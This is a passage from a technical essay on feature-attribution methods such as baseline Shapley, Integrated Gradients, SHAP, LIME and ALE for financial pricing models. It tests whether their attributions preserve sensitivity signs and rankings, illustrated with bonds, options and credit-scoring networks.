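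The paper identifies its method only as the "shap" Python package, which contains several routines, so the variant can't be determined. The routine for neural networks, DeepSHAP, applies Shapley values layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi show that its results can depend on how the network arranges a calculation, so a proof about the pricing function doesn't cover it. For a holding worth shares × price × exchange rate, with all three equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, DeepSHAP attributes a half to the exchange rate if the network multiplies shares by price first, and a quarter if it multiplies price by exchange rate first. Baseline Shapley gives each feature a third.

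Even a paper that names its SHAP variant may have used a different one. *Explaining deep neural network models for electricity price forecasting with XAI* (2025) states that it uses conditional expectations in order to explain the model and not the data. This reasoning is backwards, because conditional SHAP is the variant that brings in correlations from the data. The paper also reports using a sampling method from the SHAP library. The library's standard sampling routine treats features as independent, so if the paper used that routine, its published values are random-baseline values, not conditional ones. To trust the signs, a reader would need the name of the routine, its settings and the background data.

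Bastos and Gaspar (2024) use accumulated local effects (ALE), which suit sign questions better. ALE divides a feature's range into short intervals. For the records in each interval, it computes how the model's price changes from one end of the interval to the other, with the other features at their actual values. It then averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages along the range. Bastos and Gaspar take first and second differences of the resulting curve to approximate the Greeks. One of their two illustrations uses simulated Black–Scholes prices.

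ALE stays close to the data and keeps the sign of Delta, and in the linear example it gives a slope of 1 at any correlation. Its second differences are less reliable, because the mix of records changes along the curve. For f = ¼x₁² + x₁x₂ with a correlation of −0.8, the ALE curve has a second derivative of −0.3, the same wrong sign as conditional SHAP. ALE also describes the average record, so it can't explain a particular option.

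### The methods against the tests

In the table below, "yes" means the method passes whenever the model has the required signs at every input the method uses, and "no" means it can fail. "Data" means the expected sign depends on where the feature lies relative to the background or training data. The LIME entries assume a large, roughly normal sample that moves with the explicand, and the binned version assumes equal numbers of samples in each bin.

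| Method | Sums to a price difference | Sign of one attribution | Demand monotonicity | Average slope | Curvature of the curve | Cross difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random-baseline SHAP | Yes, from the average price | Data | Yes | Undefined | Yes | Data |
| Conditional SHAP | Yes, from the average price | No | No | Undefined | No | No |
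| Gradient, or LIME coefficient without bins | No | Only above the baseline | No | No | No | Only above the baseline |
| Either of these times the move | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| LIME with bins | No | Data | Yes, in steps | Undefined | No | Data |

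## Comparing features and assets, and why no method passes every test

Each test so far concerns one feature of one model. Risk managers also ask comparative questions, such as which of two bonds is more exposed to interest rates, or which of two stocks has more effect on the price of an option on both. Comparing partial derivatives can answer some of these questions, and when it does, an attribution method should give the same ranking.

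### Two assets

Chen and Gao call the condition for two assets first-order monotonic dominance. Model f dominates model g in a shared feature i if

∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ ∂g/∂xᵢ

whenever the shared features have the same values in both models, whatever the values of the features that only one model uses. The axiom then requires Aᵢ(f) ≥ Aᵢ(g), provided that feature i is above its baseline and the shared features have the same baseline and explicand values in both models.

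The axiom follows from linearity, average individual monotonicity and the generalised dummy property, which strengthens the ordinary dummy property by requiring that listing an ignored feature doesn't change the other attributions. The proof starts by listing every feature for both models. Each model ignores the features that only the other uses, so listing them doesn't change its other attributions. The difference h = f − g never decreases as feature i increases, so Aᵢ(h) ≥ 0 and, by linearity, Aᵢ(f) ≥ Aᵢ(g). Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients have all three properties. The ordinary sign test on f − g tests dominance, so a tester needs no new code.

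Two zero-coupon bonds, each with a principal of 100, mature in 2 and 10 years. The rate rises from 0 to 5% and nothing else changes, so both methods attribute the whole price change to the rate. The change is −9.5 for the two-year bond and −39.3 for the ten-year bond.

The slopes are −200·exp(−2r) for the two-year bond and −1,000·exp(−10r) for the ten-year bond, so the ten-year bond is more sensitive only when exp(8r) is below 5, or r is below about 20%. Above that rate, the ten-year bond has little value left to lose. If the rate rises from 20% to 25%, the attributions are −6.4 for the two-year bond and −5.3 for the ten-year bond. That ranking is correct, and a tester who expected the longer bond to lose more at every rate would report a false violation.

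Chen and Gao point out that, under dominance, the attribution should show some remaining exposure when an investor buys the more sensitive asset and shorts the less sensitive one. Buying the ten-year bond and shorting one two-year bond leaves −39.3 + 9.5 = −29.8, so the investor still loses when rates rise. Shorting 4.1 two-year bonds would cancel the loss over the whole move, but that number is an average. Hedging the next small move takes 5 bonds at a zero rate and 3.4 at 5%.

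Integrated Gradients is guaranteed to rank two assets by their sensitivity only if their slopes keep the same order along the whole line from baseline to input. The slopes of a ten-year and a thirty-year bond cross at a rate of 5.5%. With a zero baseline for both rate and principal, and a final rate of 12%, Integrated Gradients attributes −28.1 to the rate for the ten-year bond and −24.3 for the thirty-year bond. Yet at full principal, the same rise in the rate lowers their prices by 69.9 and 97.3. This breaks no axiom, because the slopes change order, but the ranking would mislead most readers. Baseline Shapley gives −34.9 and −48.6, which matches the order of the price falls.

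Baseline Shapley gets this right because it needs a weaker premise, which Chen and Guo use in their version for text. The premise compares the effect of the feature's whole move in the two models, at every setting of the other features. A rise from zero always lowers the longer bond's price more, even where its price curve is flatter.

The Black–Scholes Delta of a call option falls as the strike rises, so a call with a strike of 95 dominates one with a strike of 105 in the stock price. Neither dominates in volatility, because their Vegas cross at a stock price of about 93 with one year to expiry, 20% volatility and a 5% interest rate.

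### Two features of one model

Chen studied comparisons within one model, using credit scoring. A payment more than two months late is always worse than one that is one to two months late, so one more of the former should raise the predicted risk by at least as much. In general, f is strongly pairwise monotonic in feature i over feature j if, for every input and every c > 0,

f(xᵢ + c, xⱼ) ≥ f(xᵢ, xⱼ + c)

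with the other features fixed. For a differentiable model, this means that the slope in i is never below the slope in j. The matching axiom compares attributions per unit. If both features are above their baselines, the average slope of i must be at least that of j:

Aᵢ / (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ≥ Aⱼ / (xⱼ − x'ⱼ)

The two features must share a unit to be compared, as two stock prices do. If one is a stock price and the other a volatility, the comparison depends on whether volatility is measured in percentage points or decimals.

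Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because its two average slopes are averages over the same points, and the slope in i is at least as large at each of them. Baseline Shapley can fail. Chen's counterexample is

f = log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂)

with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (4, 1). A unit of x₁ always adds more than a unit of x₂.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ per unit | x₂ per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
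| Baseline Shapley | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The logarithm is steepest at the start. In half of the orders, x₂ switches first, and its single unit adds log(10) = 2.30. When x₁ switches first, it also covers the steep part, but its gain of 3.71 is spread over four units.

Chen found the same failure in a trained network. The network was trained on a public credit dataset from Kaggle, and its structure forced it to treat longer delays as worse. Its first three features count payments that were at least 90 days late, 60 to 89 days late and 30 to 59 days late. For a borrower with counts of (2, 1, 0), baseline Shapley attributes less risk to each of the two payments at least 90 days late than to the one 60 to 89 days late. Integrated Gradients kept the right order at every combination of counts from 0 to 2. Chen names only this violation and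 doesn't give its size, so the example shows that the problem occurs in a fitted model but not how serious it is. Chen also concedes that Integrated Gradients has a weakness here, because it evaluates the network at fractional numbers of late payments.

In the weak form of pairwise monotonicity, feature i matters more than feature j only when the two have equal values. Both methods then order the features correctly if the features also share a baseline value. Chen's example is f = 4.5x₁ − x₁² + 4x₂ − x₂² at (2, 2). With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are 5 and 4. With a baseline of (1, 0), they are 1.5 and 4, or 1.5 and 2 per unit of change from the baseline, so the order reverses.

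### Totals and units can't both come out right

Chen and Guo nevertheless prove that baseline Shapley preserves "pairwise monotonicity", but their axiom of the same name compares totals. It requires Aᵢ ≥ Aⱼ if, at every setting of the other features, moving only feature i to its explicand value gives at least as high an output as moving only feature j. *Explaining Risks* also compares totals.

Baseline Shapley passes because Aᵢ − Aⱼ is a weighted average of those differences in output. With two features there is only one such difference. In the logarithm example it is log(41) − log(10) = 1.41, which equals the gap between the two baseline Shapley values before rounding.

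The same identity shows a weakness in the 2008 put example. The index's attribution exceeds volatility's by exactly the difference between the two prices computed for market conditions that never occurred that year. The ranking of the two attributions therefore depends entirely on extrapolation.

No complete method can satisfy both versions of pairwise monotonicity. An example is a call at expiry on a basket of two shares of stock A and one share of stock B, with a strike of 308. Both stocks start at 100, then A rises by 4 and B by 1. The basket is then worth 309 and the call pays 1. A one-dollar rise in A always adds at least as much to the payoff as a one-dollar rise in B.

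| Method | A | B | A per dollar | B per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The call stays worthless if only one stock rises, so Chen and Guo's axiom requires the two totals to be equal, and completeness makes each 0.50. But the per-unit axiom requires A's total to be at least four times B's. A tester therefore has to decide whether the report should show which stock's rise accounts for more of the gain, which is a comparison of totals, or which stock the option is more sensitive to per dollar, which is a comparison of per-unit values.

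Comparing different features in different models is harder still. Chen and Guo conclude that Shapley values don't support such comparisons in general. For example, the slope of x₁·x₂² in x₁ and the slope of x₂³/3 in x₂ are both x₂². At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 1/3 to both features, while baseline Shapley assigns 1/2 to x₁ in the first model and 1/3 to x₂ in the second. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that combines symmetric monotonicity, an axiom for such comparisons, with completeness, linearity and the dummy property.

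### Four axioms and three methods

These conflicts also arise for other methods. Friedman and Moulin studied every cost-sharing rule that is additive in the cost function and has the dummy property, and asked which of four further axioms can hold together. Two of the four concern homogeneous goods, where the cost depends only on the total demand.

- **Scale invariance:** changing the unit of one demand doesn't change anyone's share.
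- **Demand monotonicity:** a user who demands more never pays less.
- **Average-cost pricing:** for homogeneous goods, users pay in proportion to their demands.
- **Upper bound:** for homogeneous goods, no user pays more than the service would cost if everyone demanded as much as that user.

| Axiom | Random-order values | Aumann–Shapley pricing | Serial cost sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No |
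| Demand monotonicity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average-cost pricing | No | Yes | No |
| Upper bound | No | No | Yes |

Only the methods in a column satisfy both of the axioms marked "yes" there, and no method can satisfy any other pair of the four axioms. Random-order values include baseline Shapley, and Aumann–Shapley pricing is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

Moulin and Shenker (1992) proposed the third method, in *Serial Cost Sharing*, for users who share a single technology. With n users, the one with the smallest demand q₁ pays 1/n of the cost of producing n·q₁. The next pays the same amount plus 1/(n − 1) of the extra cost of raising the demand of all but the first user from q₁ to q₂, and so on. *Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Purchasing a Shareable Resource* (2014) describes the extension to different goods as a path along which all demands rise from zero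 at the same speed, each stopping at its final value. For demands of 4 and 1, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then to (4, 1).

### Why the other pairs fail

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* reports from the cost-sharing literature that the only attribution methods satisfying additivity and the dummy property are averages over paths, so paths are enough to sketch the argument.

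Suppose x₁ increases while x₂ stays fixed. The cost might rise with x₁ only near one point of the old path, in which case x₁'s share falls if the new path avoids that point. Demand monotonicity therefore requires the new path to keep every stretch where x₁ moved before, and to add new movement in x₁ only beyond x₁'s old final value.

Under scale invariance, the path to a larger demand is a stretched copy of the old one. Stretching shifts any segment on which both features move together, so the old segments survive only if the features move one at a time. Only the random-order values meet this condition. Serial cost sharing also keeps the old segments, but it does so by extending the path without stretching it.

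Average-cost pricing directly determines the shares only for costs that depend on x₁ + x₂. Scale invariance extends the rule to costs that depend on a weighted sum, such as 2x₁ + 5x₂. Every polynomial is a combination of powers of such sums, so additivity determines the shares for polynomials and, in the limit, for smooth costs. The result is Aumann–Shapley pricing.

Now take the impossible pairs:

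- **Average-cost pricing and demand monotonicity.** Let the cost be min(x₁ + x₂, 1). At (1, 1), each user pays one half. At (3, 1), average-cost pricing charges the first user three quarters. But demand monotonicity adds movement only beyond x₁ = 1, where the cost has already stopped rising, so the share must stay at one half.
- **Average-cost pricing and the upper bound.** Let the cost be max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 9), with demands of 1 and 9. Average-cost pricing charges the first user 0.1. If both users demanded 1, the cost would be zero, so the bound allows no charge.
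- **Scale invariance and the upper bound.** Let the cost start only when total demand passes 2, with demands of 1 and M. The bound spares the first user, who must therefore finish moving before the total passes 2, however large M is. Since the paths for all M are stretched copies of one another, the first user must move before the second. Swapping the users gives the opposite order.

Cost sharing is a special case of attribution, so these conflicts carry over to pricing models for any linear method that has the dummy property and never gives a negative attribution when no feature lowers the price. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* only conjectures that the uniqueness results also carry over, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that critics found gaps in earlier attempts to apply them to attribution.

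### What each missing axiom costs a pricing desk

A bond with credit risk is a convenient case of homogeneous goods. If r is the risk-free rate and s the credit spread, the price c·exp(−(r + s)T) depends only on their sum. Take a ten-year bond with a principal of 100, and let the rate rise from 0 to 4% and the spread from 0 to 1%:

| Method | Rate | Spread | Rate, per point | Spread, per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
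| Baseline Shapley | −31.40 | −7.95 | −7.85 | −7.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | −31.48 | −7.87 | −7.87 | −7.87 |
| Serial cost sharing | −30.28 | −9.06 | −7.57 | −9.06 |

One point of spread and one point of rate have identical effects on the price, but only Integrated Gradients gives them equal attributions per point. A desk loses this equality if it chooses a method without average-cost pricing. With baseline Shapley the gap is small here, but for a thirty-year bond the attributions are 15.2 per point of rate and 16.9 per point of spread.

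Without demand monotonicity, a method can attribute a smaller loss to a larger rate rise, as Integrated Gradients did for the thirty-year bond.

For a typical pricing model, scale invariance is the most damaging property to give up. Moving a rate and a principal at "the same speed" has no meaning until someone picks units. For the ten-year bond with a zero baseline, a final rate of 5% and a principal of 100 dollars, serial cost sharing attributes −0.90 to the rate if it is measured in percentage points and −34.51 if it is measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The method is worth considering only when all the features share a unit, as interest rates for different maturities do.

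The upper bound matters least for prices. It prevents attributing losses to a feature that moved slightly when those losses arise only because another feature moved a lot. This is reasonable when people are splitting a bill, but a risk manager usually wants to see such an interaction.

Serial cost sharing has one advantage over baseline Shapley. Sprumont (2010), in *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method*, derived it from group demand monotonicity, the rule that when several users raise their demands, they should not all pay less. Baseline Shapley can break this rule. Suppose a contract pays the amount by which the sum of two stock prices exceeds 201, up to a maximum of 1. Both stocks start at 100, and the baseline position is zero contracts. If each stock rises by 1 and the investor holds one contract, the payoff is 1, and baseline Shapley attributes 1/3 to each stock and 1/3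 to the position. If each stock rises by 2, the payoff is still 1, but each stock's attribution drops to 1/6. Baseline Shapley therefore guarantees the order of stress scenarios only when they differ in a single feature.

### Staying inside the data

Chen and Gao hope future work will find a method that preserves all the axioms they want, including the convex-domain axiom. The path argument rules this out for any method that satisfies Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's axioms for averages over monotone paths and uses paths that don't depend on the training data. A convex training domain can be an arbitrarily thin strip around the straight line from baseline to explicand, and the only path that stays inside every such strip is that line. The method must therefore be Integrated Gradients, which violates demand monotonicity.

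Some pricing models can avoid the conflict. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* proves that the Aumann–Shapley and Shapley methods agree for every baseline and explicand if and only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function and functions of single features. The value of a foreign shareholding, shares × price × exchange rate, has this form, so a desk can explain it with Aumann–Shapley's straight-line path and get demand monotonicity without evaluating the model at the mixed inputs that Shapley uses.

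The paper also notes that every scale-invariant path method satisfies demand monotonicity when the cost function is convex. This agrees with Chen and Gao's theorem for a call whose stock price is above its baseline. The methods can still give different amounts in that case, as they did for the call with a zero baseline for stock price and strike.

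## What a passed or failed test says about the model

In each axiom, the model's sign is known and the conclusion is about its attributions. Chen and Guo reason in the same direction when they compare "stable" with "strong". People who use attributions usually want to infer the sign from the attribution, for example by concluding from a positive attribution for the stock price that the option gains value when the stock rises.

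*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) counts how often attributions for house-price predictions give floor area, building grade and traffic noise the expected sign, and says that this rate lets us deduce whether the model is behaving as expected. It also uses the rate to compare attribution methods. But a low rate could come from a bad method or a bad model, and a high rate doesn't prove that the model has the right signs.

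### What a failed test proves

If an attribution method provably satisfies an axiom, its attributions for any model with the sign pattern must pass the corresponding test. A failure larger than the numerical error therefore proves that the model lacks the pattern somewhere. If the method doesn't satisfy the axiom, its attributions can fail even when the model has the pattern, so a failure doesn't prove that the pattern is missing.

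For the two main methods, the proofs also show where to look for the fault. Below, "setting" means one combination of baseline and explicand values for the other features.

| Failed test | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of one attribution | In some setting, moving the feature from baseline to explicand changes the price in the wrong direction | The derivative has the wrong sign somewhere on the line |
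| Demand monotonicity | In some setting, the price moves the wrong way between the two grid points | No conclusion |
| Average slope | In some setting, the price has the wrong curvature between the baseline and the farther grid point | The curvature is wrong somewhere between the lines to the two grid points |
| Curvature of the curve | In some setting, the price's second difference has the wrong sign | No conclusion |
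| Cross difference | In some setting, the two features interact with the wrong sign | The mixed derivative is wrong somewhere between the two lines |

Under baseline Shapley, the inputs at which the model is faulty may describe market conditions that never occurred. The fault is then real but may not matter to the trading desk.

The first row doesn't apply to random-baseline SHAP. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example g = x₁ − x₂² at x₂ = 4, with independent features. If x₂ is uniformly distributed between 2 and 5, the average of x₂² is 13, and the attribution of x₂ is −16 + 13 = −3. If the range is 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the attribution is +12. In both cases the derivative at x₂ = 4 is −8 and g decreases in x₂ over the whole range, so the +12 is not evidence that the model has a wrong sign.

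### The unconstrained credit network

A pass proves even less than a failure, as one of Chen's credit-scoring networks shows. The network had nine input features, one hidden layer of ten neurons and no built-in constraints on its sensitivity signs. The applicant had three payments at least 90 days late, one 60 to 89 days late and one 30 to 59 days late, and the baseline was zero for every feature.

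Chen then added a second payment 30 to 59 days late to the applicant's record. The predicted probability of default should have risen, but it fell by 0.015. Those two predictions prove that the network has the wrong sign for this applicant. The attributions were much less clear. Both methods gave the feature a positive attribution before and after the change, but Baseline Shapley's rose while Integrated Gradients' fell.

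The rise under baseline Shapley is falsely reassuring. With nine features, the method takes a weighted average of the extra late payment's effect over 256 settings of the other eight. Two of these settings match the applicant's own values, because the applicant has no mortgages or other property loans, which is also the baseline value. Together, the two have a weight of 1/8. If the attributions explain the predicted probability itself, the observed fall contributes −0.015/8 = −0.0019. The attribution still rises if the extra payment raises the prediction by more than 0.0021 on average in the other 254 settings. Many of those settings describe odd applicants, such as one with no income but several open loans.

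Completeness required the sum of the attributions to fall by 0.015. The attribution for the extra late payment rose, so the other eight must have fallen by more than 0.015 in total, although none of those features had changed.

The same test results can come from a correct model or a faulty one. Integrated Gradients moved in the same direction as the prediction, but this doesn't show that it detected the fault. The method doesn't satisfy demand monotonicity, so its attribution can also fall when a model is monotone. The thirty-year bond gave the same pair of results when its rate went from 6% to 8%, although its price always falls as the rate rises.

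Chen suggests that the positive attributions indicate good performance on average. That is true only of the averages the methods compute, over the 256 settings for baseline Shapley and along the straight line for Integrated Gradients. This applicant can't learn from either average what another late payment would do.

One of Chen's inferences from the same network is valid. Before the extra payment, Integrated Gradients attributed less risk to each payment at least 90 days late than to the payment 60 to 89 days late. The method provably keeps the per-unit order when one feature always matters more than another, so the network must break that order somewhere on the line. Chen concludes that the network shouldn't be used for prediction in this case. Baseline Shapley showed the same pattern, but it can do so for a correct model too, so its result doesn't prove that the network is at fault. Because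 the line passes through fractional numbers of late payments, the fault found with Integrated Gradients may not affect real applicants. Comparing predictions at whole numbers would show whether it does.

### Attributions that are no better than a coin toss

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats inferring a model's local behaviour from attributions alone as a hypothesis test. A user sees all the attributions for one explicand and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near it, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. The user may apply any decision rule to the attributions, including a randomised one.

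Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is its probability of correctly answering "rising", for whichever rising model gives it the most trouble. Sensitivity, which here has nothing to do with Greeks, is the probability of correctly answering "falling" for the hardest falling model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every complete and linear attribution method,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

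A coin toss already achieves ½ + ½, and always answering "rising" achieves 1 + 0.

The theorem has two main assumptions. At least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of the explicand, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that follow either description near the explicand and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

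The proof's construction is easy to reproduce with prices. Suppose the baseline stock price is 80, the explicand is 100, and we want to know how a contract's price responds to the stock price between 95 and 105. Both models below depend only on the stock price and are linear between the listed points.

| Stock price | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 95 | 7.50 | 12.50 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
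| 105 | 12.50 | 7.50 |

Completeness and linearity determine the attributions, which for both models are +8 for the stock and zero for everything else. A decision rule that uses only these numbers has to treat the models alike. If it returns "falling" with probability h, it is correct for A with probability 1 − h and for B with probability h, and these add up to 1. Changing both models away from the explicand can also give them any other attribution. If they were worth 18 at a stock price of 80, the stock's attribution would be −8.

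Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a positive attribution does not, in general, imply that raising the feature raises the output, and that a zero attribution does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. They cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect.

Ordinary contracts can behave like model B. At expiry, a butterfly with strikes of 95, 100 and 105 is worth 0 at a stock price of 90 and 2 at 103. With a baseline of 90, the stock's attribution at 103 is therefore +2, but one more dollar would lower the payoff to 1. With a baseline of 97, where the butterfly is also worth 2, the attribution at 103 is zero while Delta is −1. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) describes this kind of cancellation for Integrated Gradients in general. The method gives zero attribution to any feature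 that has no effect along the line from the baseline to the input, but a feature with zero attribution may still matter, because its effects along that line can cancel.

### How often the sign misleads

The theorem concerns the worst models in a class, so we can't infer from it how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues look at a simple family of models, *f* = *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution and *x* = 1. They report that the attribution and the derivative have different signs at least a quarter of the time.

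The proof leaves out the baseline's mean, which amounts to assuming it is zero. For n = 2 and equally likely baselines of −0.8 and 0.8, the signs do disagree for 31% of the models. With a single baseline of 0.8, which also meets the stated condition, they disagree for only 2%. The derivative can change only a little between 0.8 and 1, so the attribution's sign usually matches the derivative's in that case.

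They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained 10 networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test examples per network. The classifiers' average accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%. To find the true local behaviour, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction across 20 copies of the example. They then checked whether the attributions could be used to predict whether raising the feature raised the output, and whether the output was unusually responsive to it. Each check used 40 thresholds.

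SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

The first check is too strict for SHAP and Integrated Gradients because it compares the raw attribution with a threshold. If the output rises with a feature, the attribution should be negative when the feature is below its baseline. One of the two baselines for Integrated Gradients was the average of the data, so many examples lay on each side of it. Even a linear model would produce nearly random results. SHAP has the same problem, since its baseline is the training data.

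For Integrated Gradients, dividing each attribution by the feature's change from its baseline would remove this problem. Setting the baseline at each feature's minimum, which Bilodeau and colleagues also tried, removes it too. This baseline generally did better than the average baseline, but was still often near random guessing. The experiments therefore count against reading local signs from attributions, though less strongly than the average-baseline results suggest. The theorem isn't affected, because its decision rules are allowed to use the baseline's position.

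### What restricting the model changes

This is consistent with the theorems that baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients preserve signs, because those theorems assume that the model never decreases in the feature, which excludes model B. If a network's architecture guarantees that the price rises with the feature, the class of possible models no longer meets the richness assumption and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply, but the user then knows the sign before seeing any attribution.

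A penalty on wrong signs during training doesn't change the class in this way, because the architecture can still represent model B.

Attributions can reveal the sign of a sensitivity when the user knows that the network either rises throughout or falls throughout in a feature, but doesn't know which. If the feature has risen from its baseline and baseline Shapley or Integrated Gradients gives it a positive attribution, the network must be rising in that feature. This works for a bond position that may be long or short, provided its value responds to the rate in one direction over the whole range. It doesn't work for a butterfly, because its value rises over part of the range and falls over another.

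A limit on curvature can also justify the reverse inference. Under Integrated Gradients, a feature's average slope sᵢ is the average of its derivative along the line. Let K be the largest size that

Σⱼ fᵢⱼ·(xⱼ − x'ⱼ)

reaches on the line, where fᵢⱼ are the second derivatives and the sum includes j = i. This sum is the rate at which feature i's derivative changes as t goes from 0 to 1. The derivative at the explicand therefore differs from the average slope by at most K/2, and it must have the same sign if the average slope is larger than K/2 in size.

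If the stock in the earlier one-year call example rises from 95 to 100 with everything else unchanged, the average slope is 2.94/5 = 0.588. Gamma is at most 0.021 over that range, so K is at most 0.105, and Delta at 100 must be at least 0.53. The true value is 0.637. The bound becomes useless for large moves or near expiry, when Gamma can be very high. A tester who knows the second derivatives well enough to use the bound can usually compute Delta directly.

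Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a more general version of this point. For a smooth model, every attribution method with completeness, linearity and the dummy property gives the gradient times the move, plus the attribution of a remainder from the model's curvature. When that remainder is small, the attribution has the sign that the derivative and the move imply. They conclude that completeness and the dummy property are too restrictive, and propose keeping only linearity. Dropping completeness would suit a trading desk poorly, because it needs its attributions to add up to the profit or loss.

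### Later results on what explanations can reveal

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, treat each feature's conditional SHAP attribution as a function over all inputs. They show that these functions are enough to answer every question about a model only if the models considered have no interactions between features. Option prices fail this condition because the effect of the stock price depends on the strike and the volatility. Some narrower questions still have reliable answers, such as whether the stock's contribution was positive when the price is known to rise with the stock.

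They suggest a practical check: train an additive model (a sum of functions of single features) on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original network, SHAP is generally trustworthy on that dataset. But accuracy is a weak criterion for signs, as the one-cent ripple in the call price showed.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, require only that an explanation rule out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone would allow. They call such an explanation informative. Random-baseline SHAP fails even this requirement for decision trees of unlimited depth, but meets it if the depth is limited. Gradients fail it for differentiable functions in general, even if the size of the gradient is limited. They meet it if the rate at which the gradient changes is limited too.

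Günther and colleagues prove that, in the classes where one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of explanations still rules out nothing beyond what the predictions at the same inputs already rule out. Completeness makes this less surprising for a sweep. At each grid point, the attributions of all the features add up to the price curve shifted by a constant, and the tester could have computed that curve without any attributions.

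Their remedy is to supply facts about the model along with the explanation, such as a limit on its complexity. In a pricing report, the sign pattern and the evidence for it would serve this purpose.

The result for gradients also matters to testers, because a positive Delta at a spot price of 100 does not guarantee a positive Delta at 101 unless Gamma is bounded. If Gamma never exceeds 0.022 in absolute value, as for the one-year call, a Delta of 0.637 guarantees that Delta stays positive for about 29 dollars in either direction.

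### Derivatives, re-pricing and attributions in one report

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs to learn what would happen if an input changed. If the model's slope has a known limit, enough evaluations can show, as reliably as the user wants, whether the output responds to a feature. The number of evaluations needed grows quickly when many features may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 to find out whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%.

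A trader who asks about one input at a time needs far fewer calculations. Suppose a smooth network reproduces the one-year call, and the network's Gamma is known to stay at or below 0.022. The trader computes Delta at 11 stock prices, every five dollars from 80 to 130. No price in the range is more than 2.50 dollars from one of these points, so Delta can't differ from the nearest computed value by more than 0.055. The smallest of the 11 values is 0.222, so Delta is positive over the whole range at these values of the other inputs.

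The working rule is to read local signs from the derivative, or from new prices when the move is large, and to use attributions to divide a change that has already happened. A report should include both the signs and the attributions. For example, suppose the stock rose from 90 to 100 over the past month while volatility fell from 25% to 20%. With the strike, maturity and rate held fixed for simplicity, the one-year call gained 3.58. The attributions below are baseline Shapley values.

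| Input | Change over the month | Attribution | Derivative now | Effect of a further rise, by re-pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock price | +10 dollars | +5.41 | +0.64 per dollar | +7.21 for 10 dollars |
| Volatility | −5 points | −1.83 | +0.38 per point | +1.89 for 5 points |

Volatility has a negative attribution and a positive Vega, and both are correct. The fall in volatility cost the holder 1.83, and the holder would gain if it rose from here. A reader who saw only the attribution might conclude that higher volatility lowers the option's value. Re-pricing also corrects the size of the estimate for larger moves. Delta alone gives a gain of 6.37 from another ten-dollar rise in the stock, while re-pricing gives 7.21.
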